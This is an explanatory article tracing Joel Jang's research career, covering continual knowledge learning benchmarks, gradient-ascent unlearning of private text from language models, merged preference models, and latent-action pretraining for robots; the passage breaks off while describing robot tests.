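# Joel Jang's research career: KAIST, the University of Washington, NVIDIA and Dream Labs

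## Education in Korea and early work on keeping language models up to date (2017–2022)

Joel Jang is a machine learning researcher who first studied how language models gain, update and lose knowledge, and now builds models that control robots. The technology news outlet The Information reported that he founded the start-up Dream Labs in 2026. The company launched publicly that October with $90 million in seed funding and its first robot model, Dream-1, according to its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026).

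According to his home page, Jang studied computer science at Korea University from March 2017 to February 2021, earning a bachelor's degree. He did three internships during those years. From August 2019 to January 2020, he worked on predicting machine faults under Sungho Suh at KIST Europe, the German branch of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists Suh as first author and Jang as second on a 2020 journal paper about bearing wear. Jang spent the summer of 2020 as a software engineering intern at NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest search portal. The following winter he interned at Kakao Brain, an AI company, where he worked on large-scale representation learning (training networks to turn raw data into useful numerical summaries).

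In March 2021 he joined Minjoon Seo's Language & Knowledge Lab at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university. He received a master's degree in artificial intelligence there in August 2023 and went on to doctoral study at the University of Washington.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how wrong each prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program calculates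 whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, on broad data such as a crawl of the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A test is zero-shot if the model has had no training examples for the task.

In a network of this kind, many weights jointly produce the answer to "What is the capital of France?", and the same weights help produce thousands of other answers. If training resumes on this year's news, the loss counts only errors on that news, so updates that improve the model on the new text can also make it wrong about facts it used to get right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to train on new data over time while avoiding it.

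Jang's first work on continual learning came out of the NAVER internship and aimed to detect sexual harassment and toxicity in comments on news articles. Harmless comments far outnumber abusive ones, so a classifier can look accurate while labeling nearly everything harmless. In *Sequential Targeting*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) split the training data into an imbalanced part and a smaller part with equal numbers of each class, then trained the classifier on the imbalanced part first and the balanced part last. This split turned one task into two, so training on the second part could make the classifier forget what it had learned from the first.

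To prevent that, they borrowed a technique from earlier research called elastic weight consolidation. For each weight, it adds a penalty of (λ/2) × F × (new value − old value)² to the loss in the second stage. Here F estimates how much the first stage depended on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values while letting unimportant ones change. The team reported better results than traditional methods on film reviews with an artificial imbalance and on three sets of NAVER comments, with the widest gap where the imbalance was extreme. The paper appeared in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2021.

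### Continual Knowledge Learning

At KAIST, Jang turned to the larger question of how to bring a whole language model up to date. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) set out the problem and built a benchmark for it in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*. Jang was first author, and the paper appeared in 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

They divided a model's knowledge into three kinds by comparing the old training text with the new. Lasting facts, such as a person's birthplace, are in the old text and the new text is unlikely to contradict them, so the model should keep them. Outdated facts have one answer in the old text and a different one in the new, as when Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as prime minister. New facts appear only in the new text.

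For the new text they collected 221,779 news articles from May 2020 to April 2021, about 168 million tokens. They tested T5, a model Google had pretrained on Wikipedia from May 2020 and on a web crawl from April 2019 that was roughly 750 times larger than the news collection. They measured the model's knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The native language of Lee Chang-dong is ___", and counted only exact matches as correct. They used 17,474 of these sentences for lasting facts, 924 for outdated facts and 797 for new ones, plus an easier set of 11,177 for new facts. The two smallest sets took the most labour. Crowd workers picked questions that a news article answered, and 11 hired experts then searched the old web crawl to check whether it contained a different answer or none. Jang, Ye and the third author, Sohee Yang, designed this process and checked its output.

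A single number sums up the trade-off. It divides the points lost on lasting facts by the points gained on updated and new facts together:

forgotten ÷ (updated + acquired)

Suppose a model's score on lasting facts falls from 24 to 20 percent, a loss of 4 points. Its scores rise from 2 to 10 percent on outdated facts and from 2 to 4 percent on new facts, a total gain of 10 points. The ratio is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A ratio of 0 means no forgetting, and anything above 1 means the model lost more than it gained.

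The team compared plain continued training with several methods meant to protect old knowledge. RecAdam penalises movement away from the old weights, much like the penalty in the NAVER work. Mix-Review blends some of the original training text into the new. The remaining methods freeze part of the network and add new weights. LoRA adds small matrices inside the existing layers, K-Adapter adds two or three whole layers, and Modular, the team's own method, adds a second, smaller encoder (the part of T5 that reads the input). The team started every method from the same T5 model, which has about 737 million weights, and trained most of them for four passes over the news at the same settings.

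| Method | Lasting facts (24.17% before) | Outdated facts (1.62% before) | New facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 0.28 |
| K-Adapter, 3 layers | 19.76 | 12.66 | 4.02 | 0.33 |
| K-Adapter, 2 layers | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 0.33 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 0.84 |
| Plain training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 1.08 |
| Mix-Review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 1.74 |

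With plain training, the model lost almost half of its score on lasting facts. Modular kept most of that score and still learned more than plain training did. The team picked some individual answers to illustrate the gap. Asked for the native language of Yvonne Monlaur, the plainly trained model answered French after the first two passes over the news, then Khmer, then "Malaya", while Modular answered French throughout. Asked who heads the euro zone's central bank, Modular switched from Mario Draghi to Christine Lagarde on the second pass and kept that answer, while the plainly trained model's final answer was Draghi.

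Jang and colleagues describe the ratio as the number of lasting facts forgotten for each fact gained, but it compares percentage points on sets of very different sizes. One point is about 175 probes for lasting facts and about 9 for outdated ones. Even the best methods got only about one outdated fact in eight right, and one new fact in twenty.

The ranking also changed with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a different design. Mix-Review went from worst to best and showed no forgetting. The team cautioned that the design might not be the reason, since they had also used a different learning rate (the size of each training step) and briefly tuned GPT-2 before the test. Adding weights worked well on both models, but Modular grows by about 36 million weights with every update.

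When the team trained on a tenth of the news for eight passes, the plainly trained T5 forgot more than it had after four passes over the full corpus, even though it took only a fifth as many training steps. They concluded that training repeatedly on the same text is a major cause of forgetting. Splitting the smaller corpus into two successive updates increased forgetting further, which is a problem for anyone who wants to update a model every month.

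Jang won the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship Korea for the paper in November 2022, according to his home page. The paper also began collaborations that continued through the rest of his career. Seo, the senior author, supervised nearly all of the KAIST papers. Seonghyeon Ye, the second author and a fellow member of the KAIST group, published with Jang every year from 2021 to 2025, first on language and then on robots, according to dblp. Yang worked with Jang and Ye on several more papers, and Joongbo Shin, Janghoon Han and Gyeonghun Kim of LG AI Research worked on both this project and its successor.

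### TemporalWiki

Like the models it tested, the news benchmark would go out of date. It covered one year, and people had checked its probes by hand. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a benchmark that a program can rebuild every month. Jang and Ye contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

The program compares consecutive monthly snapshots of English Wikipedia. It keeps the full text of new articles but only the new or changed text from existing ones. From August to December 2021, each month's changes contained 346 to 376 million tokens, compared with about 4.6 billion in a full snapshot.

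The probes come from Wikidata, a companion database that stores facts in three parts, such as "Mario Chalmers / member of sports team / Indios de Mayagüez". The program labels a fact changed if its relation or final entry is new since the last snapshot, and unchanged otherwise. It then discards facts it cannot match to Wikipedia's text. About 7,000 unchanged facts and 1,400 to 2,000 changed ones remained for each month.

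The team trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, in monthly steps. They mainly measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rather than accuracy. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 300 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 300 equally likely tokens. The table gives the average of the scores on changed and unchanged facts.

| Training | Time per update | September | October | November | December |
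|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | none | 375 | 386 | 386 | 405 |
| Whole snapshots | about 24 hours | 370 | 413 | 360 | 408 |
| Changes only | about 2.5 hours | 347 | 373 | 416 | 378 |
| Changes only, with K-Adapter | about 2 hours | 319 | 332 | 329 | 354 |

Training on the changes alone beat training on whole snapshots in three months out of four, with about a tenth of the computation. The model trained on whole snapshots had read every changed passage as many times as the other model, yet on the changed text it did surprisingly little better than a model that had not been updated. A plausible reason is dilution, since the changes make up only about 8 percent of a snapshot.

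The model trained only on changes forgot some of what it had known, and in every month it did worse on unchanged facts than the model with no update. K-Adapter prevented most of this forgetting and beat whole-snapshot training on unchanged facts in every month, with a twelfth of the training time. It was the most consistent method across the four months, though RecAdam had the best average in September and Mix-Review in December.

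Perplexities in the hundreds are poor, partly because the probes are facts strung together rather than natural sentences. But when Jang and colleagues briefly tuned the models on the format and scored their answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, no method reached 8 out of 100. The experiment is good evidence about which way of updating takes less compute and preserves more of a model's existing knowledge, but much weaker evidence that any of these models became a reliable source of facts.

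### What later work found

Both papers tested models that are tiny by present standards, so readers can infer little about current systems from their scores, but later work still draws on their framework. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (2023), a survey, presents the division into lasting, outdated and new knowledge in its account of continual pretraining. *TiC-LM* (2025) expands the Wikipedia test as part of a web-scale benchmark, and cites evidence that public models still do worse on text written after their training data ends.

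Jang, by then at the University of Washington, returned to the subject as fourth author of a paper from Seo's group. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked why a finished model learns new facts so badly. They used the 1- and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers had released copies saved at many points during its pretraining.

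Their explanation starts from the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had likened to a memory. Each layer holds a large set of stored vectors and, for each token, adds them together in different proportions. Knowledge entropy measures how even those proportions are on average. It fell steadily during pretraining, meaning the model relied on fewer and fewer vectors. They suspected that new facts then keep overwriting the same heavily used vectors.

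To test this, Kim and colleagues took copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining and continued training them on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. Later copies learned fewer of the invented facts and lost more of their ability on six standard tasks. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96, but all of these quantities change together over training, so the correlations alone are weak evidence of a cause. The team got stronger evidence by scaling up the weights behind the least active half of the vectors in the final model, which then learned more and forgot less. It still did not match a copy from the middle of pretraining, so the narrowing is probably only part of the cause.

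They recommend adding knowledge to such a mid-stage copy, taken about halfway through the planned training schedule. This changes the question Jang began with in 2021, because the early papers compared ways of updating a finished model, which may be a poor place to start.

All of this work was about adding facts to language models. TemporalWiki had noted that Wikipedia's editors also remove false statements, which its benchmark did not cover. In October 2022, Jang, Seo and others posted a paper on knowledge unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen text.

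## Removing private text from a trained model (2022–2023)

A language model can repeat passages of its training text word for word, including passages that contain names, phone numbers or home addresses. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite the South Korean chatbot Iruda in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Iruda gave out real people's addresses and bank account numbers, and in 2021 it led to the first lawsuit against an AI system under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act.

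Many privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data, but a language model does not store its training text as separate records that a company could delete. Removing the text from the training data and training again from the start is far too expensive to do for each request. Two existing defences, cleaning the data and training with differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result), also had to be applied before or during training. Both work best when someone can say in advance what counts as private.

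Jang and his co-authors proposed changing the finished model instead. Jang did the work as an intern at LG AI Research, where he worked from July 2022 to May 2023 while a master's student at KAIST, according to his home page. His co-authors were his two mentors there, Moontae Lee and Lajanugen Logeswaran, and Dongkeun Yoon of Konkuk University, Sungmin Cha of Seoul National University, and Sohee Yang and Minjoon Seo of KAIST. They posted the paper in October 2022, and it appeared in 2023 at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

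Jang and his six co-authors also wrote in the paper that researchers should make sure the knowledge stored in models does not violate people's privacy, intentionally or not. Since nobody can foresee every privacy concern before pretraining, they suggested that the community consider unlearning as a way to meet individual requests afterwards. They treated the right to be forgotten as an existing obligation and did not propose new regulation.

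### Reversing the training step

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for a sequence of T tokens adds up to

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

where p is the model's probability for each token. To unlearn a sequence, the team moved every weight in the direction that raises this sum. This is gradient ascent. Pushing one token's probability from 0.9 down to 0.01, for example, raises its share of the loss from about 0.11 to 4.6.

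The procedure needs only the model and the text to be forgotten. It repeats the step on that text until the model does no better on it than on text it has never seen. The team tested for this with two measures, both of which must fall below a threshold.

Extraction likelihood, which they introduced, tests whether the model can continue the text by itself. They give it the opening of the sequence, let it write the rest, and count how many of its runs of n consecutive tokens also occur in the real remainder. They then average over openings of different lengths:

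ELₙ = [Σ overlapₙ(model's continuation, real remainder)] ÷ (T − n), summed over T − n openings

overlapₙ = (n-token runs in the continuation that also occur in the remainder) ÷ (all n-token runs in the continuation)

Memorization accuracy, which they took from earlier work, gives the model the correct text before every token and asks only for the next one:

MA = (tokens that the model ranks first) ÷ (T − 1)

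As an invented example, let the text be "Ana Ruiz lives at 12 Elm", with each word counted as a token and n set to 2. If the model continues "Ana Ruiz lives" with "at 12 Oak", only one of its two word pairs, "at 12", appears in the real remainder, so the overlap is 1/2. If the other three openings produce no matches, extraction likelihood is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/2) ÷ 4, or 12.5 percent. If "at" and "12" are the only correct words among the model's five next-word guesses, memorization accuracy is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent.

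The experiments used n = 10. The team set the thresholds by averaging each measure over 10,000 unseen sequences of 200 tokens, which gave 5.5 percent for extraction likelihood and 34 percent for memorization accuracy for the largest model. The second figure is high because anyone who knows English can guess many next words without having memorized the text.

### What the experiments found

The team used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model family pretrained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They chose the sequences to forget from 15,000 passages that other researchers had found easy to extract. In the main experiment, they unlearned 32 sequences at once and averaged the results over five random draws. They checked the models' general ability on nine multiple-choice and similar tasks, scored by accuracy, and on four dialogue tasks, scored by F1 against a reference reply.

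Jang and his co-authors compared unlearning with two alternatives. The first was removing duplicate passages from the training data, which makes memorization less likely. They represented this approach with OPT, a family of Meta models trained on such data. The second was differentially private decoding, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and blends its word probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary when it generates text.

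| Model | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorization accuracy (%) | Nine tasks (%) | Dialogue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| after unlearning | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| with private decoding | 0.0 | 27.4 | not tested | 7.3 |
| OPT, 125 million | 8.6 | 52.9 | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| after unlearning | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |
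| with private decoding | 0.0 | 24.2 | not tested | 6.9 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 25.6 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 12.9 |

The largest model forgot the passages and lost only 0.4 points on each set of tasks, while the smallest lost nearly all its ability to hold a conversation. The middle model, with 1.3 billion weights, kept its accuracy on the nine tasks, but its dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the text, about 11 compared with 17 for the smallest. Private decoding blocked extraction completely but made every model worse at dialogue. Removing duplicates helped much less with these passages, though the comparison with OPT is imperfect because its training data also differed from GPT-Neo's in other ways.

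Jang and colleagues estimated that pretraining OPT took about 3.5 million times as much computation as unlearning 32 passages from the 1.3-billion-weight model, and about 4.3 million times as much at the largest size. A developer could handle many deletion requests with one retraining, but could not batch millions of them and still respond as quickly as the law expects.

Unlearning many passages at once lowered the models' accuracy. When the team unlearned 128 together, the average on the nine tasks fell from 52.3 to about 44 percent even for the largest model. When they split the same 128 into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, accuracy hardly fell. Earlier groups stayed forgotten, and later ones took only a pass or two to forget. The team suspected that the passages resembled one another, so forgetting some made the rest easier to forget.

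The damage also depended on the kind of text removed. Ten passes over eight passages of Enron emails lowered the 1.3-billion-weight model's scores by 0.4 points on average, while the same treatment with patent descriptions lowered them by 4.5. Removing lists and code generally did less damage than removing ordinary prose, plausibly because prose shares more patterns with the language the model needs for other tasks.

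### Gradient ascent as a way to improve a model

The best runs gained 8 to 10 points at every model size on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but these were extreme cases. The smallest model started at 37.6 percent, and its scores ranged from 2.6 to 45.6 percent across the five draws of 32 passages.

Yoon, Jang and colleagues followed up the gains in a short paper, also at ACL 2023, titled *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*. Yoon and Jang contributed equally. The team applied at most 15 steps of gradient ascent to OPT models, using a single random passage of 200 tokens. They did this 300 times for each of three model sizes, with a new passage each time.

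Dialogue improved fairly consistently. The best modified versions of the 2.7-billion-weight model scored 14.7 F1 on test data, up from 13.8 for the original and slightly above an unmodified model with 6.7 billion weights. Human judges comparing 100 replies found the modified model's more coherent 43 percent of the time and the original's 17 percent, with the rest tied. Passages of computer code, which OPT's developers had not deliberately included in its training, worked better than familiar text.

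On eight classification tasks, the typical run made the smallest and largest of the three models worse. The method also depends partly on luck and needs labelled data, since Yoon and colleagues chose the best of up to 15 steps by checking each against examples from the tasks themselves. They acknowledged this and suggested looking for a signal that would not need such examples. The paper gives evidence that briefly training a model to make a random text less likely can help, but does little to explain why.

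### Why the method damages models

Jang and colleagues had already seen signs of damage that were not in their main table. Perplexity on the Pile rose from 17.8 to 578 for the smallest model and from 10.4 to 17.9 for the largest. They argued that gradient ascent flattens the model's probabilities, which raises perplexity even when the most likely word stays the same. That is a reasonable explanation for the largest model, whose task scores barely changed, but it cannot fully explain the results for the smallest, whose dialogue score fell by almost three quarters.

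Later work traced much of the problem to the loss function. A token's loss rises without limit as its probability approaches zero, so gradient ascent can always raise it further, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains, and only the stopping rule halts the process.

Two of the original co-authors, Cha and Lee, worked on a remedy with a new team in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024). The team calculated how a step of gradient ascent changes the score behind each token's probability. The step lowers the unwanted token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 when the model gives the token a 90 percent probability and 0.99 when it gives 1 percent, so the method pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. It also raises the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

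*SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, points out that the method also gives the model nothing to write in place of the old text. The effect appears in one of the 2022 paper's examples, where the unlearned model was asked to continue an illustrator's blog and wrote "I've been working on it for a while now" over and over.

Cha and colleagues replaced the loss with

1 + p(unwanted token) − p(most likely other token)

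which training lowers. This value always lies between 0 and 2, and the step concentrates on swapping the unwanted token for the best alternative. If the model gives the unwanted token 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, the loss is 1.85. Once those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.6, it is 0.45.

They repeated the GPT-Neo experiment while also training on some ordinary Wikipedia text to protect what the model should keep. For the smallest model, adding this text to gradient ascent cut the final perplexity from 578 to 54, and changing the loss as well brought it to 18.1, close to its original value. The dialogue score ended slightly above its original level. For the largest model, all three versions did about equally well on the nine tasks, and the new loss mainly improved perplexity. These changes convincingly repair the damage the original method caused.

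Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, dropped gradient ascent. They train a copy of the model to memorize the unwanted text even better, then move the original weights in the opposite direction. If memorizing raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.1, a setting of 4 moves the original weight four times as far the other way, from 1.0 to 0.6. Their main comparison does not show the "catastrophic collapse" to which they say gradient ascent is prone. On TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn and then forget facts about invented authors, gradient ascent barely changed the general utility of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which went from 0.635 to 0.633. But the model forgot little. On a scale where a model retrained without the facts scores 1, gradient ascent scored 0.014 and the best version of the new method scored only 0.068.

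### Whether the text is gone

A model that passes the 2022 thresholds no longer reproduces a text under two particular tests, but its weights may still hold traces of it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenUnlearning* that rewording a question or training the model a little further can bring back material that seemed forgotten. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish suppressing an answer from removing its source, and hold that a successful test supports a claim of removal only for the conditions tested.

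Jang and colleagues accepted part of this in 2022, writing that their threshold depended on the choice of unseen text and that real extraction attempts might be more complicated than varying the length of the opening. They still described the result as a privacy guarantee, which is a stronger claim than their tests can support.

A stricter standard compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the text. If the two behave alike, an observer cannot tell that the text was ever in the training data. Gradient ascent can fail this standard by forgetting too little or too much, because unusually poor performance on a passage also reveals that the model was once trained on it. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on a scale where 0 means no detectable difference and a negative value means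 the model forgot too much. For a Llama 2 model trained on company emails, one version of the test gave 0.06 before unlearning and −0.56 after gradient ascent, so by this measure unlearning made the model easier to distinguish from the retrained one.

### Who the averages leave out

The 2022 paper defines forgetting for a single sequence, but the team used average scores as an approximation for groups. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) unlearned 32 passages from the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo until the group's average memorization accuracy met the threshold of 33 percent. Eight passages had fallen below 10 percent, but five were still above 60, so the unlearning would have done little for anyone whose data was in those five.

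Their remedy still uses gradient ascent but checks each passage after every pass. It applies the next step only to passages still above a limit, so it skips those the model has already forgotten.

Wei and colleagues tested whether unlearning works systematically less well for some people's data. In the Enron emails, Houston's area code appears 135,307 times and that of Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. The team took emails containing phone numbers, replaced only the area code with the rarest one, and compared how much trace of each version remained after unlearning. With GPT-2, the gap from a retrained model after gradient ascent was 0.089 for the original emails and 57 percent larger, at 0.140, for the altered ones. Across methods, models and datasets, results were at least 20 percent worse for rare data in most cases.

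The difference existed before unlearning, at 0.190 against 0.283, so gradient ascent reduced everyone's exposure without closing the gap. With Llama 2, the pattern for gradient ascent reversed on two of the three tests, apparently because the method had overshot so far on ordinary emails. The finding is a solid warning about random samples, but it does not give a fixed penalty for every method. "Minority" here means any underrepresented value in the data, such as a rare area code, not necessarily a social group.

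### Where gradient ascent stands now

Before 2022, researchers had used gradient ascent to make image classifiers forget. Jang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to chosen passages in a language model. Their procedure was simple enough to become a common baseline in later work. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, still includes it, credits it to them and calls it "the fundamental strategy to unlearn".

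Few researchers now recommend the plain version. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) pairs it with training on text the model should keep. Negative preference optimization, a widely used successor, makes smaller updates for each example as the model becomes less likely to produce it, which addresses the flaw that Cha and colleagues identified. According to Xu and colleagues, it balances forgetting and usefulness better on TOFU. Another successor, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted text instead of using the output loss.

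Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on ten measures, and SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, came first. Gradient ascent combined with retained text moves ahead when privacy is left out of the score. Jang and his co-authors introduced gradient ascent to protect privacy, but Xu and colleagues point out that this combined version does badly on privacy because it behaves differently from a retrained model, even though it suppresses the target text strongly.

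Since 2022, many deployed systems have also begun to retrieve text from document stores and keep memories of past conversations. Deleting a passage from a model's weights does not remove copies held in those places. Xu and colleagues found that existing tests of models cannot show that such a system has removed someone's data.

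## The University of Washington and the move from language to robots (2023–2024)

Jang began his PhD at the University of Washington in September 2023. His advisers were Luke Zettlemoyer, who works on language processing, and Dieter Fox, a roboticist who also worked at NVIDIA. The education section of Jang's home page dates the doctorate "Sep. 2023 - May 2025 (on leave)", but the work history on the same page gives the end date as "Present". Neither entry mentions a completed degree. Zettlemoyer's page at the University of Washington lists former students up to 2025, and Jang is not among them, so he probably went on leave without finishing.

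Jang began his first research in Seattle before his doctorate, as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute. From June 2023 to January 2024, he worked there on adapting language models to individual users. His mentors were Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, Yuchen Lin and Yejin Choi.

### Training separate experts

The AI2 project used parameter merging, which combines separately trained models by averaging their weights. Jang had already tried this at KAIST and LG AI Research in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. At the time, researchers commonly fine-tuned one model on hundreds of tasks, each phrased as an instruction, so that it could handle new tasks without being given examples. Jang, Kim and colleagues instead trained 296 experts on one task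 each. Each expert added about 100 million new weights to the same frozen T5 model, which had 3 billion.

Seven of the experts beat T0-3B, a model of similar size trained on all the tasks together, on 11 unfamiliar datasets. The best expert, trained only on a set of reading questions called Cosmos QA, averaged 54.6 percent against T0-3B's 51.4. But the team identified it by its score on those same 11 datasets, which biases the comparison in its favor. Its whole advantage came from three datasets that test choosing how a passage continues, and it averaged about a point worse than T0-3B on the other eight. On 13 further tasks, it led by 1.3 points.

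Two other results are more relevant to the AI2 project. The team could add eight new experts without any loss on earlier tasks, because training one expert left the others unchanged. They also merged a summarization model with a translation model. The merged model was better at writing summaries in another language than a comparable model trained on many tasks, scoring 2.7 points higher on a measure of overlap with reference texts.

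### Personalized Soups

Developers often turn a pretrained language model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score preferred replies higher. The language model then writes many replies, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Because a single reward model learns from everyone's choices, it cannot satisfy both a reader who wants two sentences and one who wants two pages.

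*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) divided preferences into three dimensions with two opposing options each. An answer could be suited to a primary school pupil or a PhD student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly in tone. Picking one option from each dimension gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, but the team needed to train only 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 models, one for each option. Ten such dimensions would give 1,024 combinations and need only 20 models.

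To answer someone who wants simple, concise and friendly replies, the program averages the weights of the three matching models. If a weight is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three models and each model counts equally, it becomes 0.5 in the merged one. This requires no further training. Another team had already merged models trained with different rewards, and Jang and colleagues presented their work as extending this approach to conflicting preferences.

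They started from Tulu, an open model with 7 billion weights, and used 10,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave most of the feedback in place of people, choosing between replies based on one preference at a time. They mainly compared merging with a single model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into each prompt. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, ignoring ties.

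| Method | Judged by GPT-4 (%) | Judged by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, merged as needed | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| One model, reinforcement learning on all combinations | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| One model, imitating replies GPT-4 preferred | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Original model, preferences in the prompt | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary human feedback training | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Original model, no preferences given | 44.0 | 42.4 |

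GPT-4 ranked merging first, while the 24 crowd workers preferred the model trained on all combinations. In direct comparisons between those two methods, GPT-4 chose the merged models in 174 of 328 decided cases, and the crowd workers chose the jointly trained model in 86 of 153. Both margins could easily be due to chance. Merging did about as well as joint training, a good result for a method that never trains on the combinations.

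The test used only 50 prompts, though, and the team also used them to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and was then a judge. The paper's two tables of human results also disagree in places. For example, the original model's win rate against the imitation-trained one is 41.4 percent in one table and 33.0 percent in the other.

Personalization also had a drawback. When the team asked GPT-4 only which reply was better in general, ordinary training on human feedback did best, and the merged models did about as well as the original. The main evaluation didn't score accuracy, and the sample replies to "Is a banana a fruit or a herb" include invented words and a story about ancient Greeks and Romans sending love letters in bananas.

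The strongest argument for merging is that new preferences are easy to add. Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic tones, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They trained two more models for the merging method, but had to retrain the rival on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 rated the merged models higher in 59 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. The paper appeared in 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference.

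### Why robots lack training data

From March to September 2024, Jang interned at NVIDIA's robotics lab under Fox and Ajay Mandlekar. Jang does not explain on his home page why he changed fields, but his main paper from the internship uses an approach from language models, pretraining on plentiful raw data and then adapting the model with a small amount of expensive data.

The paper is about vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a model that already understands images and text. This requires recordings that pair each camera image with the command the robot received at that moment. Most of these recordings come from people steering robots by remote control. OpenVLA, then a leading open model, learned from 970,000 such demonstrations. The internet has far more video of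 people handling objects, but that video contains no robot commands, and a human hand differs from a robot gripper.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang et al., 2024) proposed a way to use such video. The method and the resulting models are known as LAPA. Jang and Seonghyeon Ye, collaborators since KAIST, contributed equally, and Ye was then an intern at Microsoft Research. The five senior authors included all three of Jang's academic advisers, Seo, Zettlemoyer and Fox. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

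### Learning actions from pairs of frames

The first step is to train a network on pairs of frames from the same video, 0.6 seconds apart for robots and 2.4 seconds apart for people. One part, the encoder, sees both frames and produces a short code. The other part, the decoder, sees only the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the second frame. Training reduces the squared difference between the real frame and the reconstruction:

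L = ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖²

In most experiments the code had four symbols, each from a set of eight, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 different codes. This is far too few to describe a whole image. Since the decoder already has the first frame, the code is most useful when it captures what changed between the two frames. The team calls this code a latent action.

Nobody assigns meanings to the codes in advance, but many turned out to have a recognizable one. When the team gave the decoder images of different robots and the code 1-1-3-2, the reconstructed arm moved down and to the left each time. In videos of people, some codes also represented camera movements.

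In the second step, the encoder labels every frame in the video collection with a latent action. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model then learns to predict that label from the current frame and the written instruction. The model is not given the later frame, so it has to learn which movement would help carry out the instruction.

The model still outputs a code that no robot can execute. In the third step, the team replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on a small number of demonstrations with real commands, which specify how far to move and turn the robot's hand. For tests on a physical robot, they used 150 demonstrations for each of three tasks.

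### What the tests showed

The three tasks were knocking over an object, covering an object with a towel and putting an object in a sink. Each model had 54 attempts with a Franka arm, which tested it on new combinations of objects, new objects or new instructions such as "Pick up a spicy object". A model earned partial credit if the arm reached the correct object but failed to finish the task.

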